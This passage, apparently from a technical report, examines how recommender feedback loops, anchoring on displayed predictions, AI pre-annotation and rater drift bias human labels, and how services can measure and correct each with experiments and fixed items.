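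The aim is to learn what ratings would result if someone set the recommendations by hand, regardless of what the model had learned. Past data affect the recommendations only through the model's estimate, so adjusting for that estimate is enough. To do this, each rating is weighted by the inverse of the probability that the recommender, given its estimate at the time, would recommend that item to that person. Other weighting methods often estimate this probability from facts about the user, such as age, but here the recommender's software can supply it.

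Ordinary weighting would require every possible set of recommendations to have some chance in every round. A service that never recommends the same film twice breaks this condition, because a film's chance drops to zero once the subscriber has seen it. Krauth and colleagues prove that a modified method still gives unbiased estimates under three assumptions:

1. Recommending an item to one person does not affect other people's ratings, or that person's ratings of other items, in the same round.
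2. The ratings that a recommendation would produce have the same distribution in every round.
3. Every person–item pair has some chance of recommendation in at least one round.

For a round in which a film was unavailable, the method borrows the rating from a round in which it was available. In the simplest version, the service recommends one film to one person per round and never repeats a pair. If there are *n* possible pairs, the service recommended this one in round *s* with probability *P*, and *t* rounds have passed, the rating's weight is

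*n*/(*n* − *s*) × [(*t* − *s*) + (*n* − *t*)/(*n* − *s* + 1) × 1/*P*].

Suppose there is one subscriber, four films and two rounds so far. The rating from round one gets a weight of about 2.3 if its film had a 70% chance of being recommended, and 8 if it had a 10% chance. The rating therefore counts 3.5 times as much at 10% as at 70%, while under ordinary weighting it would count seven times as much. The difference comes from the term *t* − *s*, which lets the rating stand in for later rounds when the service could not recommend the film again.

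The researchers tested CAFL only in simulations. In two simulated services, one based on MovieLens data, it predicted ratings and ranked items better than ordinary retraining did. A model trained on random person–item pairs still did better than CAFL in most cases. CAFL made users' recommendations less alike in one service and more alike in the other.

They also repeated a simulation by Pan and colleagues with 3,000 users and 1,000 items rated from 0 to 10. The mean squared error was 2.00 without correction, 1.90 with Pan and colleagues' weights and 1.82 with CAFL. The average absolute error fell from 1.09 points to 1.02, a modest gain in conditions that suited the method. Each user's 100 top-ranked items were ten times as likely to be shown as the rest, but any item the user had not yet seen could still appear. A service that always shows its ten highest predictions would give most films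 no chance of appearing, which would violate the third assumption.

CAFL accounts only for which items users are shown. Its main example assumes that users rate every recommended item and that the set of users never changes. A service would need to estimate separately the chance that a user rates an item and the chance that a user leaves.

### Changes in the raters

The second assumption, that ratings keep the same distribution in every round, rules out drift, such as Ana's stricter scoring. Krauth and colleagues say engineers could extend CAFL with a model in which preferences vary over time, but they do not test this. The causal graph also has no arrow from recommendations to people's later preferences, so it excludes the possibility that the recommender changed them.

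*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes feedback loops caused by unbalanced data as "orthogonal" to those caused by changing preferences, since unbalanced data can bias a recommender even when preferences never change. Preferences can also change when the sample is perfect. The LaunchCast listeners rated songs drawn at random, but they had already been using a station that adapted to their ratings. Their answers therefore reflect their taste in 2006, including any changes the station had already caused.

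In the horror film example, suppose every subscriber scores half a star lower a year later. Fans now give the film 4 and the others give it 2. Weighting produces a mean of 3, which correctly describes current ratings, but it cannot show that the mean used to be 3.5 or whether the recommender caused the fall.

Weighting can increase the effect of a rating error on the mean. Suppose the original 100 non-fans each see a prediction one star too high, and anchoring raises their ratings by 0.35, from 2.5 to 2.85. This raises the raw mean by 0.07, because they gave only a fifth of the ratings. It raises the weighted mean by 0.175, because weighting counts them as half of the subscribers. The weighted mean of 3.675 is still much closer to the true mean of 3.5 than the raw mean of 4.17 is, but all the remaining error comes from anchoring.

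## Measuring how far a displayed prediction pulls the rating

To remove that error, a service has to know how much the displayed number moved the ratings. Researchers measure this by changing the number at random. A random change is unrelated to what people would otherwise have thought of the item, so if ratings move with it, the display must be the cause. Comparing people who saw a 4 with people who saw a 2 doesn't isolate this effect, because if the predictions are any good, people who saw the 4 will give higher ratings even without anchoring.

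### Experiments with films, television and jokes

For *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley's team asked people to re-rate films they had already rated. When the screen showed no prediction, people mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When it showed a supposed prediction one point above or below the earlier rating, the new rating tended to move in that direction. But they were rating from memory, and someone who had half forgotten a film might reasonably treat the number as a reminder.

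*Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues) reports experiments on people who had just seen the item. In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some read that a recommender predicted they would give it 1.5 stars, and others read that it predicted 4.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. They showed the prediction before the episode, after it, or before it with a warning that the system was at an early stage and its prediction was tentative. One group saw no prediction. Each group had about 30 people.

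| Message | Mean rating after "1.5" | Mean rating after "4.5" | Shift per displayed star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.23 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.18 |
| Before the episode, with the warning | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. Showing the prediction before the episode had about the same effect as showing it afterward, so it probably did not change how people experienced the show. The researchers think it influences people as they decide on their rating. With groups this small, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

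The warning seems to have weakened the effect. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), a later journal article on these experiments, concludes that anchoring depends on how reliable the system seems and is therefore more than a reaction to a number. The evidence for this is weak. Ratings given after high and low predictions differed by 0.70 stars without the warning and 0.25 with it. Judging by the spread of ratings in each group, the difference between those gaps is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

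The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new people. Each watched a programme for which the system predicted between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. The screen showed that prediction unaltered, raised by 1.5 stars, or lowered by 1.5 stars, or it showed no prediction. On average, people rated the programme 0.40 stars above the system's real prediction when the display was too high and 0.12 below it when the display was too low. Ratings therefore shifted by about 0.17 stars for each one-star change in the displayed prediction.

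The third experiment produced the figure of 0.35 that Ana's example uses. In it, 61 participants each rated 50 jokes so that the recommender could learn their taste, then rated 40 more with predictions on the screen. The researchers left ten of these predictions unchanged and shifted the other 30 by up to 1.5 stars in either direction, with five jokes at each size of shift.

| Shift in the displayed prediction | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |
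|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating minus the real prediction | −0.53 | −0.41 | −0.23 | −0.20 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

The slope of the best-fitting straight line through these points is the pull per displayed star. Because the shifts are balanced around zero, the slope equals the sum of each shift times its result, divided by the sum of the squared shifts: 2.43/7 = 0.35. The points lie close to the line, and the researchers found no significant curvature in individual participants' ratings.

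However, the correlation between the shift and the rating ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across participants, with an average of 0.37. Some people followed the displayed prediction closely and others hardly at all. A film service that adopted 0.35 would be using an average from 61 people rating jokes, and the same researchers found an effect roughly half as large for television.

### Does the number change more than the rating?

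Participants in these experiments faced no penalty for inaccurate ratings. To test whether the effect persisted when money was involved, the same researchers asked people to name a price between 0 and 99 cents for digital songs. Participants had to sample each song first, so they were not relying on the recommendation to know how it sounded. According to the 2022 review by Adomavicius and colleagues, raising the displayed rating by one star raised the price people would pay by almost 20%. The Carlson School of Management's page about one of the researchers, *Shawn Curley*, puts the increase at 10–15%.

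Either figure makes carelessness a poor explanation. The experiment also rules out people copying a number onto the same scale, since they saw stars and answered in cents. The experiment does not show whether they came to value the song more or used the prediction as evidence of a fair price. The difference matters for labels, because a buyer might stand by the price but still not want the prediction to affect a rating of her own enjoyment.

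The review describes an experiment in which people rated jokes. Seeing other users' average rating pulled their ratings about as much as seeing a personalised prediction did, and displaying both had about the same effect as displaying one. A service that hides its prediction but still displays the average may therefore do little to reduce the pull on ratings.

### Changing the display

A redesign could remove the pull if it depended mainly on how the predicted rating is displayed. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues compared seven displays that were either used in practice or modelled on real ones. Each participant rated jokes with one type of display, and the researchers raised some predictions and lowered others by one star.

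| Display | Gap between ratings after high and low predictions | Shift per displayed star |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Stars only | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Vague number | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Precise number | 0.80 | 0.40 |

All seven gaps were clearly above zero. Making a displayed number vaguer hardly reduced its effect. The binary display and the vague graphic had significantly smaller effects than the precise number, but most of the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance.

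A second experiment suggests why graphics did better. Participants saw either a graphic or a number and answered with either a graphic or a number. The gap was 0.70 when both were graphics and 0.79 when both were numbers, but only 0.49 and 0.55 when the two formats differed. Graphics therefore seem to do better largely because raters usually answer in numbers. A service that also replaced its rating scale with a graphic could lose most of the benefit. Netflix's combination of a "percent match" with thumbs up or down avoids matching formats, though the 2022 review mentions it only as something worth testing.

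Lists without predicted ratings pulled later ratings less than any of these displays. The review reports that labelling a list as a person's top recommendations had no discernible effect on later ratings unless predicted ratings appeared beside the items. This held for personalised lists and for lists ranked by average rating. The researchers could not compare high and low predictions here, so they compared lists labelled as top recommendations with lists without that label. They could have missed a small effect. Still, this is the best evidence that a recommender can help people choose without anchoring their ratings, although the order of the list will affect which items get rated.

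### Labels suggested by a machine

Paid annotators often work from pre-annotations, where a model proposes a label and a person accepts or corrects it, which saves time. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this with 2,784 online workers, who had to find companies' greenhouse gas emissions in tables from their reports. Above each table, the workers saw a value "according to the AI" and a question asking whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, using the kinds of error that language models had made on the task. Experts had already established the right answers.

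Each worker checked ten tables. To test whether a first impression of the AI would last, the researchers made the suggestions in the first three tables either all correct or all wrong. Four of the other seven suggestions were wrong. The researchers also randomly varied whether workers who rejected a value had to enter the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% of workers would receive a bonus.

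When rejecting a suggestion meant extra work, workers rejected fewer, including fewer wrong ones. Overall accuracy barely fell, because they also rejected fewer correct ones. But the two kinds of mistake affect a feedback loop differently, because accepting a wrong suggestion puts the model's own error into its next training set, apparently approved by a person. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion creates no extra work for the person judging it.

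The other two changes made no meaningful difference. Workers who had just seen three wrong suggestions were about as likely to miss later errors as workers who had seen three right ones, and the bonus did not improve accuracy. These results are reassuring for a ten-table task, but they are weak evidence about someone who has been accepting a model's suggestions for months.

Differences between the workers mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI. Those with a more favourable view missed more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about these workers might explain the difference. A company whose annotators are mostly AI enthusiasts should still check whether they are approving too many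 wrong suggestions.

Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented values and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. The suggestions may not have caused the misses, since workers who did not understand the rules might have chosen a wrong value without help. The experiment measures how well people check a model's suggestions, but it had no group that worked without them, so it cannot show how much they change people's answers.

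To measure the pull, an engineer could give the same table to three randomly chosen groups of annotators, suggesting the right value to one group, a particular wrong value to another and nothing to the third. If 10% of unaided annotators enter that wrong value and 40% do so when the AI suggests it, the suggestion accounts for the difference of 30 percentage points. As with star ratings, the engineer compares the groups, but uses the share of annotators who enter a value because separate answers can't be averaged.

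Agreement between annotators cannot replace this test. Beck and colleagues point out that earlier studies reporting good results from pre-annotation often judged quality by how far annotators agreed. If three people accept the same wrong suggestion, they agree perfectly. Beck and colleagues also cite work finding that mistakes made with pre-annotation are more systematic than mistakes made without it, so adding annotators who see the same suggestion will not average them out.

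### Running the experiment on a live service

A film service can measure its own pull by adding a small random shift to some of its displayed predictions. For each rating, it records the model's real prediction *m*, the shift *d* and the rating *r*. It then fits the line

*r* − *m* = *a* + *bd*,

where *b* is the pull per displayed star and *a* is the average difference when the shift is zero. Subtracting *m* removes much of the variation between films and people, which makes *b* easier to estimate.

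A shifted prediction can also change who watches. If the service displays a 5 for the drama instead of a 4, it may attract people who would give it only a 2. Their low ratings would lower the average among people shown the higher number and hide some of the anchoring. Laboratory researchers avoid this by deciding what people watch. A live service could wait until the film has ended and show the shifted prediction on the rating screen. The sitcom experiment suggests that this would give a similar estimate to showing it earlier, at least when people rate immediately.

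The shift also has to fit on the scale. Adding a star to a prediction of 4.5 would exceed the maximum of 5, and capping the result would reduce the shift to half a star. The joke experiment used its largest shifts only for predictions between 2.5 and 3.5. If a service does the same, its estimate applies only to the middle of the scale.

If ratings vary around the model's predictions by about one star, as they did in the joke experiment, then 2,500 independent ratings with shifts of plus or minus one star would estimate *b* with a standard error of 0.02. Half-star shifts would need 10,000 ratings for the same precision. The smaller shift is probably worth the extra ratings, because users would have less reason to notice it. It is below the average error of 0.68 stars that Adomavicius and colleagues found in the best of seven joke recommenders. Cosley's team found that people can detect manipulated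 predictions. Joseph Konstan, a member of the team, says in Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* that a system that lies may gain influence for a while but loses trust in the long run, so it would be better to tell raters that some of the predictions are experimental.

### Correcting the ratings

Once a service has an estimate of *b*, it needs an assumption about how the pull works before it can correct a rating. The simplest is that people move a fixed fraction of the way from their own rating towards the displayed prediction. If *q* is the unaffected rating and *p* the displayed prediction, then

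*r* = *q* + *b*(*p* − *q*).

This formula is an illustration, and no experiment has established it. With *b* = 0.35, *q* = 3 and *p* = 4, it gives Ana's rating of 3.35, so the prediction appears to be off by 0.65 stars instead of 1. Every error shrinks by the same proportion, so a model with a true mean squared error of 1 will appear to have one of 0.42.

Solving for *q* recovers the unaffected rating:

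*q* = (*r* − *bp*)/(1 − *b*).

For Ana, this is (3.35 − 0.35 × 4)/0.65 = 1.95/0.65 = 3. The calculation requires the service to have stored the prediction it showed her, because today's prediction for the same film may be different.

The correction makes ratings noisier because dividing by 0.65 multiplies their random variation by about 1.54. It therefore takes about 2.4 times as many corrected ratings to get an equally precise average. The correction also magnifies rounding errors. If the service accepted only half stars, Ana would enter 3.5 instead of 3.35, and the correction would return 3.23.

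Correcting with the wrong *b* introduces a new error. If the true pull were 0.17, as in the second television experiment, Ana would give the drama 3.17. Correcting with 0.35 would turn that into 2.72, which is further from 3 than the rating she entered. Differences between people cause the same problem even when *b* is right on average. Suppose two people would both give a film 3 and both see a 4. One ignores the number and enters 3, while the other has a pull of 0.7 and enters 3.7. Correcting both with 0.35 gives 2.46 and 3.54. The average is 3, but each label is wrong by about half a star, and a recommender learns from individual labels.

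The experiments show that altering the displayed prediction moves the rating, but they don't establish the formula's further implication that unaltered predictions draw ratings towards themselves. With *b* = 0.35, displaying unaltered predictions should reduce the spread of ratings around them by up to 35%. In the joke experiment, the standard deviation of the difference between rating and prediction was 1.07 stars with no prediction displayed and 0.97 with an unaltered one, a fall of only 9%. Random variation in which star people click could hide some of the reduction. The comparison is also rough, because the jokes without predictions came last and only about half the participants rated them. Still, it suggests that the formula may overstate the effect of unaltered predictions, in which case inverting it would push ratings too far from the predictions.

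The formula could also fail when predictions are very inaccurate. The 2022 review describes a model of product ratings in which people conform to earlier ratings that are close to the product's quality but react against ones that are far from it. The review treats this as a conjecture that needs testing. The joke experiment shifted predictions by at most 1.5 stars, so it cannot show whether someone who would give a film 1 star moves towards a predicted 5 or away from it.

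A service can check the correction by hiding all numbers for a random sample of ratings. If the other ratings, once corrected, have a different average or spread from the sample, the correction is wrong. Randomly shifting the displayed numbers would not reveal this alone, because it measures how ratings respond to a number but not what raters would give without one.

### Preventing the pull instead

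A service that never displays a number before someone rates does not need to estimate *b* or the form of the pull. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) stresses avoiding anchoring when collecting ratings, and the 2022 review says only that some methods of correcting old ratings "show promise".

Ana saw the predicted 4 before she chose the drama, so removing the prediction from the rating screen may not return her rating to 3. People in the sitcom experiment saw the number before an episode of more than 20 minutes, and their ratings still moved towards it. According to the review, researchers know little about whether the effect lasts for a day or a month. Until they know more, the safer design is an ordered list without predicted or average ratings. Users lose some information about how strongly the service expects them to like each film, but the order still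 gives them most of the help in choosing.

Asking paid annotators for their own answer before showing them the model's prevents anchoring, but it gives up much of the time that pre-annotation saves. A reasonable compromise is to collect independent answers for a random sample of items and for the whole test set, where anchoring would make the model look better than it is. Annotators can then use suggestions on the remaining items if the pull measured on the random sample is small enough to accept or consistent enough to correct.

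Ratings that people have already given still need correction. If the service trains on them as they are, part of each old prediction's error passes into the next model. If the service has no record of which prediction was displayed, it cannot apply the formula, and giving those ratings less weight may be better than guessing.

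## Detecting and removing a moving standard with unchanged items

A rater's standard can change even if the service never displays a prediction. After a year of well-chosen films, Ana's scores all fell by half a star, so a 3 from her now means what a 3.5 used to.

Fixed items are unchanged items that people rate again in later periods, and they can reveal a moving standard. If the ratings fall, the cause must be the raters or the conditions in which they rate, because the items haven't changed.

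### Absolute and comparative labels

An absolute label, such as a star rating or a verdict of "acceptable", records whether an item reaches some level, while a comparative label records which of two items a person prefers. Chen and colleagues use a simple model of a voter on Chatbot Arena to show why the two kinds of label respond differently to a moving standard. Voters there can pick the better of two answers, call a tie or vote that both are bad.

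The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities *a* and *b*. She votes "both are bad" if both qualities are below her threshold *r*, and otherwise picks the better answer. For example, if the qualities are 6 and 5 out of 10 and her threshold is 5.5, she picks the first answer. If her threshold rises to 7, she rejects both, although she still thinks the first is better.

She might also reject both because she has started reading more closely. If she notices an invented citation in the first answer, she may lower her rating of its quality from 6 to 4, and then neither answer reaches 5.5. The recorded vote is the same in both cases.

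Chen and colleagues explain rising thresholds with adaptation-level theory, the psychological theory that people judge each thing against a reference formed from everything similar they have experienced. Better chatbots raise the reference, so an unchanged chatbot seems worse. Scores can also drift upwards, as in an online labour market the researchers cite, where average feedback rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

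### Votes on unchanged AI models

The 1.26 million votes in the Arena study date from May 2023 to August 2024, and all compare models that did not change. Some were dated versions that companies publish as fixed. Others were models whose developers had released a final set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The researchers excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model. Arena chose which models each voter saw and revealed their names only after the vote, so a model's reputation could not affect the vote.

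The researchers compared votes only within the same pair of models, so that improvements in the available models would not hide changes in the voters. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Most pairs appeared for only a few months, so this estimate links many short, overlapping series. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

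The extra rejections replaced votes for one of the answers, while ties stayed about as common. From January to August 2024, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the votes that picked an answer, with no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell to as much as 9.4 points below its May level before levelling off. Few people were voting then, on a small set of early models, so the fall may mean little. But the evidence that comparisons stayed stable comes mainly from less than eight months of votes.

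The researchers repeated the analysis on many subsets of the votes to test other explanations for the rise.

| Votes compared, always within the same pair | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| Adjusted for the language, content and difficulty of the prompt | 1.63 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts in one-question conversations | 1.30 | 0.17 |
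| Dated models from OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Within periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Within periods between any changes to the voting page | 1.03 | 0.31 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same voter on the same pair | 2.30 | 0.68 |
| First votes only, by month of arrival | 1.25 | 0.13 |

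Harder prompts do not seem to explain much of the rise. Adjusting for seven kinds of difficulty barely changed the result, and the rise appeared even on easy questions. By one calculation, unrecorded changes in the prompts would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to account for the whole trend. But that figure assumes prompts could explain 2.6% of the variation in votes, and it falls to 2.7 if they could explain 10%.

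The public data also lack the text of the prompts, so the researchers could not compare votes on identical questions. Questions about recent events are a possible problem, because they get harder every month for an unchanged model, which has no information about events after its training. None of the difficulty tags measures this. It would take many such questions to produce the full change, though, since the share of rejections for the same pair rose 17.8 points between May 2023 and August 2024.

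A company can also alter how it runs an unchanged model, for example by adding hidden instructions or limiting the length of answers. Only 8 of the 40 models the researchers checked gave answers of stable length. The rise among pairs of those 8 was smaller, at 1.16 points a month, so such alterations may account for part of the main result. The smaller figure could also reflect the particular models and months involved. Changes to the website are a less likely cause, because the share of rejections moved about as much on arbitrary dates as when Arena made major changes to the voting page.

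The same voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. But the researchers identified voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a whole office. A regular voter with a new address would look like a newcomer, which could exaggerate how harsh newcomers are. Seeing a strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, which fits a standard that rises slowly.

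Voters therefore probably became harder to satisfy, by perhaps one to two and a half points a month, but this evidence does not establish why. The researchers had no record of which AI systems people used elsewhere. The average quality of Arena's models also rose almost in a straight line over the period, so anything else that grew steadily would fit the votes equally well. Voters may have raised their threshold or started reading more closely, and the votes alone cannot show which. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this with answers that contain known flaws. If raters began to catch more planted errors, for instance, they would be reading more closely. A company might want to keep the effect of closer reading in its labels even if it wanted to remove the effect of a higher threshold.

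### When examples of a category become rare

A recommender or filter can move raters' standard just by changing what they see. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students that share then fell in stages to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. Students who saw an unchanging mix did not shift in this way.

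This experiment had only 21 participants, but the effect appeared again in six more experiments. It persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked students to be consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students seems to have weakened the effect but not removed it. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer borderline dots blue. The effect also extended to more complex judgements. As threatening faces became rare, students saw more neutral faces as threats. In the last experiment, 84 students reviewed research proposals and rejected more of the ambiguous ones as the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%.

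Moderation labels could drift in the same way. Suppose moderators label posts as hateful or acceptable, and a filter trained on those labels removes the most hateful posts before anyone reviews them. As the filter improves, hateful posts become rare in the moderators' queue. If the moderators react as the students did, they will start to label merely rude posts as hateful. The next filter will then remove rude posts too, which makes the queue milder and may lead moderators to widen the category again. The share of posts they label hateful might hardly fall, so the filter would appear to have achieved little.

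No experiment here tested working moderators, who have written rules and do the job for months. Feedback can also reverse the effect. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task online, cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, and analysed 51 people's answers. People widened the category of blue when they got no feedback, but narrowed it when they saw after every answer whether they were right.

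Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can monitor. Without feedback, people notice that they rarely answer "blue" and may compensate by saying it more often. With feedback, they notice that many of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious. This caution can persist. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had already done the task with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped.

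A moderation team that receives constant corrections might therefore miss hateful posts instead of flagging too many posts. The service can measure a shift in either direction by slipping the same borderline posts into the queue each month. It should give no feedback on these posts, because feedback could itself shift the standard. It should also include only a few, because a large batch would change how common hateful posts are in the queue.

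### Re-scoring old examination scripts

Examination boards have long used fixed items to tell whether scores rose because essays improved or because examiners became more lenient. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes trend scoring, in which current raters re-score responses from an earlier sitting. Li and Brown (2013) did this with random samples of old responses to an English-language test in *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections*. If last year's raters gave a set of scripts an average of 3.4 and this year's raters give the same scripts 3.2, scoring has become 0.2 points stricter. The board can then add 0.2 to this year's scores.

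Drift in exam scoring can be very small. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scoring became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. In total, this changed students' results by less than one point on scales with ranges of 432–582 points. Ignoring drift because of that result would still be risky. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* found that drift had no consistent direction across grades or subjects, but adjusting for the raters still changed which students counted as proficient.

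Close supervision may be one reason examiners drift less than Arena's voters seem to. According to the Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring*, scoring programs commonly mix expert-scored responses into the raters' work. Raters who disagree with the experts too often may have to retrain or may lose the job.

Training and practice can also move a standard. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people label attempts at social influence in written dialogues. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, then the original 30 again. On the second pass, experts listed an average of 3.27 possible consequences per dialogue, up from 2.28, while non-experts hardly changed. The average number of influence techniques identified rose from 2.06 to 2.29 among experts and fell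 from 2.68 to 2.51 among non-experts. These opposite changes may be due to chance, but if they are real, they were hidden in the overall average, which only moved from 2.43 to 2.42.

The choice of old scripts affects the result. Suppose 900 of 1,000 essays deserve to pass, and examiners make the wrong decision on one essay in ten. They pass 820 essays, of which 810 deserve it, and fail 180, of which 90 deserved to pass. A year later, equally accurate examiners re-mark 100 of the passes and 100 of the fails. They pass about 89 from the first group and 50 from the second, for a total of 139, whereas the original examiners passed 100 of the same 200 essays.

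The new examiners look much more lenient, although the standard hasn't moved. Half of the original fails were mistakes, and the board overrepresented those mistakes by choosing so many fails for re-marking. A random sample avoids the problem, since the pass rate would be about 82% in both markings. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (2023) reports that the selection of papers can profoundly affect the usual measures of re-scoring. Donoghue and Sgammato compared the usual analysis with one that accounts for how the papers were selected, and found that only the second was effective. A film service would make the same mistake if it chose its fixed films for their unusually high ratings.

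A board can also keep the scorer fixed instead of the scripts. *Using Automated Scoring as a Trend Score* (Trapani, Bridgeman and Breyer, 2014) evaluated an automated essay scorer for this purpose. An unchanged program cannot become stricter, but it will repeat the errors in old labels if it was trained on them, and it may misjudge new essays that differ from its training essays.

### Correcting for the shift

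Suppose a company updates its chatbot between January and June and asks raters which of its answers they would reject. They reject 20% in January and 24% in June. In both months, the company also mixes the same saved questions and answers from other chatbots into the raters' work. Raters reject 15% of these answers in January and 20.7% in June, a rise of 5.7 points. If the same shift affected the chatbot's own answers, raters using January's standard would have rejected 24 − 5.7 = 18.3% of the June answers. By that standard, the chatbot improved by 20 − 18.3 = 1.7 points, even though its raw rejection rate rose.

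The estimated improvement of 1.7 points combines four percentages, so it carries the sampling error of all four. If each percentage came from 2,000 independent ratings, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the company could not distinguish it from no improvement. Reducing the standard error to 0.5 points would require about 25,000 ratings for each percentage.

The fixed answers should appear among the ordinary ones, on the same screen and in the same weeks. Otherwise an event that affects every rating in a particular week could look like a change in the chatbot. On Arena, allowing for such events raised the standard error of the main estimate from 0.07 to 0.18.

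Raters may also remember a fixed item and repeat their earlier rating, as people may have done in the experiment by Cosley's team. The fixed items will then show too little drift. One remedy is to divide the items at random into two sets. Half the raters rate one set in January and the other in June, and the remaining raters do the reverse. The same people then rate in both months without rating any item twice.

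An unchanged item can still become worse for its purpose. A saved answer about the current tax rate will be wrong after the rate changes, so raters can reject it without having become stricter. Saved answers therefore work best for questions whose correct answers will not change. Chen and colleagues recommend saving the question as well as the answer, which is a tighter control than their own method of keeping the model fixed while people asked it new questions.

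Fixed items should also be about as good as the product's answers. Suppose raters' perceptions of an answer's quality follow a bell curve, and everyone's threshold rises by a fifth of a standard deviation. Answers that raters used to reject 20% of the time would now be rejected 26% of the time, and answers that they used to reject only 2% of the time would be rejected about 3% of the time. The standard changed by the same amount for both, but subtracting the first group's 6-point rise from the second group's rate would make that rate negative. This was less of a concern on Arena, where the monthly rise was between 1.63 and 1.76 points for weak, middling and strong pairs.

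### When the shift differs between items

Subtracting a single shift assumes that raters have become stricter about every item by the same amount. A recommender can break this assumption by changing people's taste for one kind of item. Suppose a film service's subscribers have become 0.3 stars stricter about every film, but have also come to like slow dramas, which adds 0.5 stars to their ratings of those films. The service has five fixed films and compares the change in each with the average change in the other four.

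| Fixed film | Change in its rating | Average change in the other four | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | −0.3 | −0.175 | −0.125 |
| Thriller | −0.3 | −0.175 | −0.125 |
| Documentary | −0.3 | −0.175 | −0.125 |
| Musical | −0.3 | −0.175 | −0.125 |
| Slow drama | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

The average change across all five films is −0.2. If the service added 0.2 stars to every new rating, comedies would still be rated 0.1 too low by the old standard and slow dramas 0.4 too high. Predicting each film's change from the other four reveals the problem, because the prediction for the slow drama is far off.

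This works best when only one fixed film belongs to the affected kind. If half the fixed films were slow dramas, the dramas left in would partly hide the change in the one left out, so it is better to leave out all the films of one kind together.

Even then, the comparison shows only that ratings of slow dramas moved differently from the rest. The same table would result if subscribers had become 0.2 stars more generous about everything and had lost 0.5 stars' worth of interest in the other four kinds. The first explanation is simpler because it needs only one change in taste, but a service that gets people to watch many slow dramas might well put them off the other kinds. And if the recommender had raised people's liking for all films equally, leaving films out would not reveal the change.

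Chen and colleagues ran this check on 18 Arena models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly shifts in rejections using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted those shifts from the votes on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models showed a clear rise. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall, so most but not quite all of the shift was common to all the models.

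The correction would also have removed the effect of harder prompts or a new voting page if these had affected every model equally. This makes the correction more useful, but it also means that its success does not show that the voters caused the shift.

Leaving out models cannot reveal differences between groups of voters either. Rejections rose by 1.53 points a month for prompts in English and by 3.75 for prompts in Korean. Part of the gap may arise because the English and Korean votes cover different models and months. Still, a company that used fixed English items to correct Korean labels could leave more than half of the drift in those labels uncorrected.

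### Collecting comparisons or discounting old labels

Comparative labels, such as Arena's votes, are much less sensitive to how strict a rater is, but they still change when taste changes, as they would if Ana came to prefer slow dramas to thrillers. They also cannot show whether either of the films being compared is worth recommending. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, so that a service can track the two judgements separately.

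Working conditions might affect comparisons too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that sustained stress could push many paid raters' choices in the same direction. If so, averaging over more raters would not remove the error. They present this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured such an effect.

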